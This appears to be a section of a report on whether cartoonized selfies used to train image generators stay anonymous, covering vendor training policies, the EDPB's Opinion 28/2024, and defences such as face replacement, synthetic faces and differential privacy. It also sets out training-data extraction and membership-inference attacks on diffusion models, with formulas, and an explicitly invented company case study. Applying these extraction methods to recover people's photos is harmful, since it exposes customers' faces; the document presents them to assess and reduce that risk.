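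How well the cartoon hides the person matters only if the developer trains on cartoons alone. A model trained that way can't reveal more about a face than the cartoons and their captions contain, so if those are anonymous, the model is too. Training on pairs of original photos and cartoons means training on ordinary photographs of customers, however abstract the cartoons are. Developers may also keep the user's prompt as a caption, and a prompt can contain a name.

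### What OpenAI, Google and Meta say

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in June 2026, counts uploaded images as user content and says the company may train its models on it unless the user opts out. A help page, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, says ChatGPT improves by training on people's conversations. A conversation in which someone asks for a cartoon would normally contain the photo, the request and the result, which amounts to a pair of images with a caption. Opting out covers only new conversations. If a user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. By default, it doesn't train on what business customers send or receive, including through its API, the interface that other companies' apps use.

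Google collects both the photos people share with Gemini and the images Gemini generates, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying questions and answers (May 2026). While the Keep Activity setting is on, Google uses this material to improve its services, including by training generative models. If a user turns the setting off, Google doesn't train on their later chats unless they send feedback. According to the *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, Google doesn't use personal data in Google Photos to train generative models outside that service. But if someone shares one of those photos with Gemini, Gemini's rules apply.

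Meta says it trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's interactions with its AI features, and that the data may include personal information. In *New Facebook Feature Suggests Edits and Collages to Share* (2025), Meta says it doesn't use pictures from a phone's camera roll to improve its AI unless the user edits them with its AI tools or shares them. In *Facebook's Opt‑In Camera Roll Suggestions in the EU and UK* (2026), the exception covers pictures that people publish or share in interactions with an AI feature. Under either wording, asking Meta's AI to turn a private photo into a cartoon may make the photo available for training.

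OpenAI and Google also have exceptions for data that no longer identifies anyone. OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the content and separated it from the account for training. Google says the Gemini activity settings don't control its use of chats to create anonymized data. Neither company says that redrawing a photo is enough to de-identify it. A smaller company with similar terms that did take that view could keep a customer's cartoons after she opted out or deleted her account, and she couldn't check whether they were really de-identified.

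### Copies of training pictures

An image model can memorize a training picture, meaning that it can produce a near-copy. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed this for Stable Diffusion. They took the captions of the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in its training data and generated 500 images from each. A model normally draws something different each time, so if at least 10 of the 500 came out nearly identical, they suspected a memorized picture. They then compared it with the real one:

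distance = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of the two pictures at position i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. They counted a distance of 0.15 or less as a copy.

The search for 350,000 images produced 94 copies, or 109 including those identified by eye. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person. Most copied pictures had appeared at least 100 times in the training data. Imagen, a larger Google model, memorized a larger share of the pictures tested. It had memorized 23 of the 1,000 most repeated pictures, and it also reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual ones, each of which had appeared only once. Unusual faces may therefore be at risk of being copied even in a collection without duplicates.

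Later methods need less information about the training data. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes one that uses no captions. Sharma and Martiniani added noise to a picture, used the model to remove it, and repeated this thousands of times. The picture sometimes settled into an image that kept returning for more than 2,000 rounds, and many of these images were memorized stock photographs, logos or shop templates. The experiments covered only Stable Diffusion v1.4, an old model, and a small model trained on tiny pictures, so the result may not carry over to current models. But it shows that deleting captions doesn't necessarily prevent someone from recovering memorized pictures.

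The risk is much higher when a developer continues training an existing model on a small set of pictures, which is called fine-tuning. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, recovered about 20% of the training pictures in most of their experiments. Their attacker has both the original model and the fine-tuned one, as anyone does who downloads a fine-tuned model from a sharing site. At each step, both models estimate the noise in an unfinished picture, and the attacker exaggerates the difference between them:

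guided estimate = tuned + (w − 1) × (tuned − original)

If the original model's estimate at one point is 0.2, the tuned model's is 0.3 and w is 3, the guided estimate is 0.5. Because the difference between the models comes from the new pictures, exaggerating it steers the output toward those pictures. The attacker generates many images this way, groups the similar ones and takes the most central image from each group.

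Some of the models in these experiments had trained on ten paintings by each of 20 artists, so an artistic style doesn't prevent memorization. At the same rate, someone might extract about three selfies from a model fine-tuned on 15 from one customer, which is a good reason for Prisma Labs to delete such models after use.

*Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, lists the defences against memorization that Carlini and colleagues proposed: removing duplicates, training with differential privacy, and planting test pictures known as canaries to see whether anyone can extract them. With avatars, ordinary duplicate detection may keep both a watercolour and an anime portrait of the same woman, because their pixels are very different. The company would do better to limit the number of pictures per customer. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes a method that steers the model away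 from a memorized picture while it generates an image. But as Wu and colleagues note, defences applied during generation don't stop someone who has the model's full weights, because that person can run it without them.

### Was she in the training set?

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a particular picture was in a model's training set. This can reveal something private even when the picture is already known. For instance, if a clinic trained the model on cartoons of its patients, learning that someone's cartoon was in the training set would reveal that they were a patient.

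Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, found a way to test whether a picture was used to fine-tune a model, using only the model's finished images. Even the noisiest version of each picture that a diffusion model trains on contains a trace of the original, which keeps about 7% of its strength in Stable Diffusion. They argue that the model learns to use this trace. Their attacker runs a candidate picture backwards through the public version of the model to produce noise containing traces of the picture, then gives this noise and a caption to the fine-tuned model. If the result is close to the candidate, the picture was probably in the training set.

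The attack had an AUROC of 0.90 and identified 21.8% of training pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. If half the candidates were in the training set, 96% of its positive answers would be right, but if only one in 100 were, 18% would be right. The attacker also needs the exact picture and control over the starting noise, and a chat assistant doesn't normally offer that control.

The woman with the cartoon may instead want to know whether a company trained on any picture of her. Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) call this identity inference in *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*. They cover parts of a face, such as the eyes or mouth, and check how consistently the model rebuilds it, expecting more consistent results for people in the training data. They report a success rate of 92% on a model trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild, using a method that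 needs full access to the model. The 92% is hard to interpret because they divided the collection by picture, so some people may have had pictures both inside and outside the training set. They used only photographs, so whether an ordinary selfie could reveal that a model had trained on someone's cartoon is an open question.

### Names and faces

A model can also learn what a person looks like without copying any picture. Carlini and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got a clearly recognizable one. Its distance from even the closest training pictures was above 0.3, so it did not count as memorization under their definition. They note that new pictures of real people can still harm privacy.

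Unlike Obama, a private customer doesn't appear in a very large number of captioned photographs, but the company's folder may contain dozens of her avatars. If the captions include her name, training on them could teach the model to connect her name with her face. Removing names from captions is an easy way to prevent this. The model might still produce her face for an unrelated request, but nobody could get it by typing her name.

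No published experiment seems to have trained an image generator on stylized faces and measured both how much it leaked and how useful it was. Yun and colleagues and Peng and colleagues trained recognizers on stylized faces, but their goal was to improve recognition. The extraction studies used photographs, paintings and objects. An experiment to fill this gap would train separate copies of the same generator on photos, on cartoons and on photo-cartoon pairs, then compare the quality of their output and run extraction and membership tests on each. It would also use an adapted recognizer to check whether any output showed a real person from the training set.

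### When a model itself is anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because it consists only of numbers. Hamburg's regulator had argued earlier that year that large language models don't store personal data, partly because their weights contain fragments of language that aren't linked to a particular person. Carlini and colleagues had already noted disagreement among lawyers and engineers over whether a model that can reproduce a picture "contains" it.

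Under the opinion, regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone extracts personal data directly from the model, and that someone obtains it through queries, deliberately or by accident. As in Recital 26, regulators should consider the means reasonably likely to be used.

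The opinion lists evidence that a developer can offer, including how it chose and cleaned the data, whether it used privacy-preserving training, and how well the model withstood attacks such as membership inference and training data extraction. Regulators can also look at the developer's records, and may conclude that the developer failed in its duty of accountability if the records don't show that the measures worked.

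Some models fail the test because of what they are designed to do. The board gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. A model fine-tuned on a customer's selfies to draw her portrait seems to fail for the same reason.

If a company trained on personal data without a legal basis, a regulator can fine it or order it to delete the data and, in some cases, the model. The opinion also says that if a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect whether the model can be used lawfully. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous, and regulators have a reason to examine those claims closely.

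Since the SRB ruling, which came nine months after the opinion, a firm that receives a model and can't extract anything from it might argue that the model isn't personal data in its hands. The argument is weak if the weights are public, because anyone with better tools can then attack them.

### Replacing the face

A company that needs realistic portraits, but not of particular people, can replace the faces before training. Kung, Varanka and colleagues (2025), in *NullFace*, describe a tool that does this with an existing diffusion model and no further training. It first works backwards from the photo to the noise from which the model could regenerate it. Then it regenerates the picture while steering away from the person:

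guide = −λ × embedding of the original face

The embedding comes from ArcFace, and a larger λ makes the new face differ more from the original. The tool reuses the original noise, so the pose, gaze, expression and background stay largely the same.

The table gives the share of altered faces that a recognizer matched to the original person in different tests.

| Test | CelebA-HQ | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
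| Whole face changed, recognizer not stated | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| The same faces after an attempt to reverse the change | 0.31% | 0.35% |
| Eyes and mouth kept, AdaFace | 0.21% | 0.34% |
| Eyes and mouth kept, FaceNet | 0.29% | 0.38% |
| Eyes and nose kept, AdaFace | 30.56% | 23.68% |

Kung and colleagues don't say which recognizer produced the lowest figures, 0.08% and 0.11%. In a separate test on 1,000 people from each collection, also with the whole face changed, AdaFace matched 0.1% and 0.5%, and FaceNet matched 0.4% and 0.6%. Both were ordinary recognizers, different from the one inside NullFace, and Kung and colleagues don't report adapting either to its output.

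Kung and colleagues also made only a mild attempt at reversal. They ran the altered face through the same process again, hoping that a second negation would cancel the first, and did not train a recovery network. Negating an embedding doesn't destroy the information in it, because similarity(−a, b) = −similarity(a, b) for any two embeddings a and b. If the new face's embedding were exactly opposite the old one's, a searcher could find the original by looking for the photo with the *lowest* score. A generator probably can't draw a face that lies exactly opposite, but the check takes little effort and is worth running for anyone relying on the tool. Kung and colleagues took the idea of negation from FIVA, one of the tools whose faces Rosberg and colleagues could match again after recovery.

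Some replacement tools delete the face and draw a new one without using the original. The results for DeepPrivacy in *Fantômas* suggest that this leaves less to recover. When Kung and colleagues compared a version of this approach with NullFace, it had match rates of 0% to 0.1% but preserved expression, gaze and pose less well. Losing the customer's exact expression may not matter much for training a cartoonizer. The company could replace the face in each selfie, draw a new cartoon from the edited selfie and train on those two pictures, neither of which would show the customer's face.

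The photo would still show her tattoo, clothes and room, because these tools change only the face. Wei and colleagues also note that editing a picture after taking it leaves the raw photo exposed until the edit is done. The company could limit that exposure by having the customer's phone replace the face before uploading anything.

### Fully synthetic faces

The company could avoid using customers' photos by generating its training pairs. Toonification is a simple way to do this, because any random latent code produces both an invented photo and a matching cartoon.

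An invented face can still resemble a real person, because the generator learned from real photographs. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) examined six synthetic datasets made for training face recognizers and found that all of them contained pictures that leaked samples from the generator's training photographs. So a synthetic dataset can expose people who never used the app, and the company should compare its generated faces with those training photographs if it can get them.

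A safer source is a set of faces rendered from 3D models, such as DigiFace-1M. These faces look less natural, and a cartoonizer trained only on them may do badly on real selfies with poor light, glasses or a hand in front of the mouth. Consenting volunteers could supply a smaller number of real photos to cover those cases.

### Differential privacy

The other options change the pictures, while differential privacy changes the training. It is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record has little effect on the finished model. For any set S of possible models, and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record:

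P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. The usual way to achieve the guarantee is to limit how much any one record can change the model in each training step, then add random noise to the combined change.

The guarantee also caps every membership inference attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet:

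TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Ignoring δ, with ε = 1 no attack can identify more than 2.7% of training pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. Lian and colleagues' attack identified 21.8% at that rate, which would be impossible at any ε below about 3. At ε = 8 the formula's limit is far above 100%, so it no longer restricts attacks, though the added noise may still help in practice.

The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If the company protects each picture with ε = 1 and a customer has 12 pictures, her overall guarantee weakens to ε = 12. The company should therefore treat all of a customer's pictures as one record, which requires more noise or more customers.

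The noise also makes the model worse. When Carlini and colleagues tried differential privacy on a small diffusion model, training failed even at an ε of around 50. A developer can reduce the damage by first training on pictures that need no protection, then using differential privacy only for fine-tuning. The guarantee covers only the model, so a leaked folder of cartoons would be just as identifying.

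### Consent and deletion

The simplest alternative is to stop claiming that the pictures are anonymous. The company treats them as personal data, asks customers for permission to train on them, and deletes them on request. It can then use pairs of real selfies and cartoons, which are probably the most useful material for a cartoonizer. The dataset will be smaller, since many customers will refuse, and the people who agree may not be typical.

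A company can delete a customer's pictures on request only if it keeps a record of which pictures belong to whom. Keeping that record is better for the customer than storing the files without names, although it removes any doubt that the data is personal.

Removing a person from a finished model is harder. *You Don't Need All That Attention* lists several proposed methods for "unlearning", which adjust a model after training so that it no longer reproduces particular examples. Proving that such a method has removed everything is difficult. Training a new model without the person's pictures and deleting the old one is more reliable, and a small company that fine-tunes an existing model can do this every few months. It should tell customers about the delay before they agree.

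### An invented example: a million pairs

In this example, the company and all its results are made up. The company has a million pairs of selfies and cartoons from 80,000 customers and wants to train a new cartoonizer on them. It also wants to tell customers that the cartoons are anonymous.

The company first checks how its current tool works. The tool feeds a face recognizer's embedding into a diffusion model, as InstantID does, so the company expects the cartoons to still resemble the people in the photos.

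The paper's other tests use five photos from each of 3,000 volunteers, who gave explicit consent. Photos from 1,000 of the volunteers are reserved for testing, and the rest are used to train the attacks. Each cartoon is compared with a photo other than the one it was made from.

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary recognizer, threshold 0.5 | 2% of same-person pairs match |
| Ordinary recognizer, 0.1% FPR measured on the app's own cartoons | 38% match |
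| Adapted recognizer, 0.1% FPR | 71% match |
| Recovered photo and ordinary recognizer, 0.1% FPR | 55% match |
| Friends of the volunteers, shown the cartoon without a name | 8 in 10 name the person |
| Cartoons with a legible sign, uniform or tattoo | 9% |

The first row understates how many pairs the recognizer can match, because its threshold of 0.5 comes from photographs. At a threshold suited to the app's own pictures, the same recognizer matches 19 times as many pairs. The adapted recognizer does better than recovery, so the company judges the cartoons by the adapted recognizer's result. If a searcher had photographs of all 80,000 customers, a match would be right less than 1% of the time, because about 80 strangers would also match, but if an employer suspected that a cartoon showed one of 20 colleagues, a match would be right 97% of the time.

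One of the app's styles is nearly abstract and has a match rate of only 31%. A manager suggests calling just those cartoons anonymous, but the company decides against it because about a third of the people in them would still be matched at a strict threshold.

The company still has the selfies, so the cartoons are legally personal data in its hands, regardless of the test results. Deleting the selfies would not change much, because the company could match most of the cartoons to its own customers, so it drops the claim of anonymity.

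To gather training data, the company next asks all its customers for permission, and 24,000 agree. They have 300,000 pairs, and the company takes at most four per person, or 96,000 in total. It removes the prompts and adds 500,000 synthetic pairs to make up the shortfall. It tries customer-level differential privacy, but the cartoons come out blurred, so it trains without it.

The company also tests the finished model. A membership attack at a false positive rate of 1% identifies 16 of 1,000 training pictures, where guessing would find about 10, a difference that could be due to chance. An extraction attack on 3,000 randomly chosen training pictures recovers none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1% (3 divided by 3,000, at 95% confidence), or 96 of the 96,000 pairs.

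Because unusual pictures are at greater risk, the company also attacks the 500 that differ most from the rest. This time it recovers a near-copy of a selfie of a man with a large facial tattoo. Under Opinion 28/2024, the risk must be insignificant for every person in the training data, which it isn't for this man. The company removes his pictures and the other outliers and trains again. The second model passes the same tests, but the company still treats it as personal data because the first result showed that its training method can memorize a face. It keeps the weights private and trains a new version every three months without the pictures of people who have withdrawn.

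The company can now tell customers that it trains only on the pictures of people who agreed, that it removes their prompts before training, and that its latest extraction tests recovered no training pictures from the current model. It can't say that the cartoons are anonymous or that the model contains no personal data. Its notice to customers reads: "Your cartoon may still be recognizable as you, to software and to people who know you."

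A different tool might have justified calling the cartoons anonymous. The company would have had a good case if the adapted recognizer had matched only 0.1% of same-person pairs at an FPR of 0.1% (no better than chance), recovery had added nothing, and friends had done no better than guessing, and if it had then cropped out the backgrounds and deleted the selfies and every record linking the cartoons to customers. It would still have had to repeat the tests as recognizers improved.
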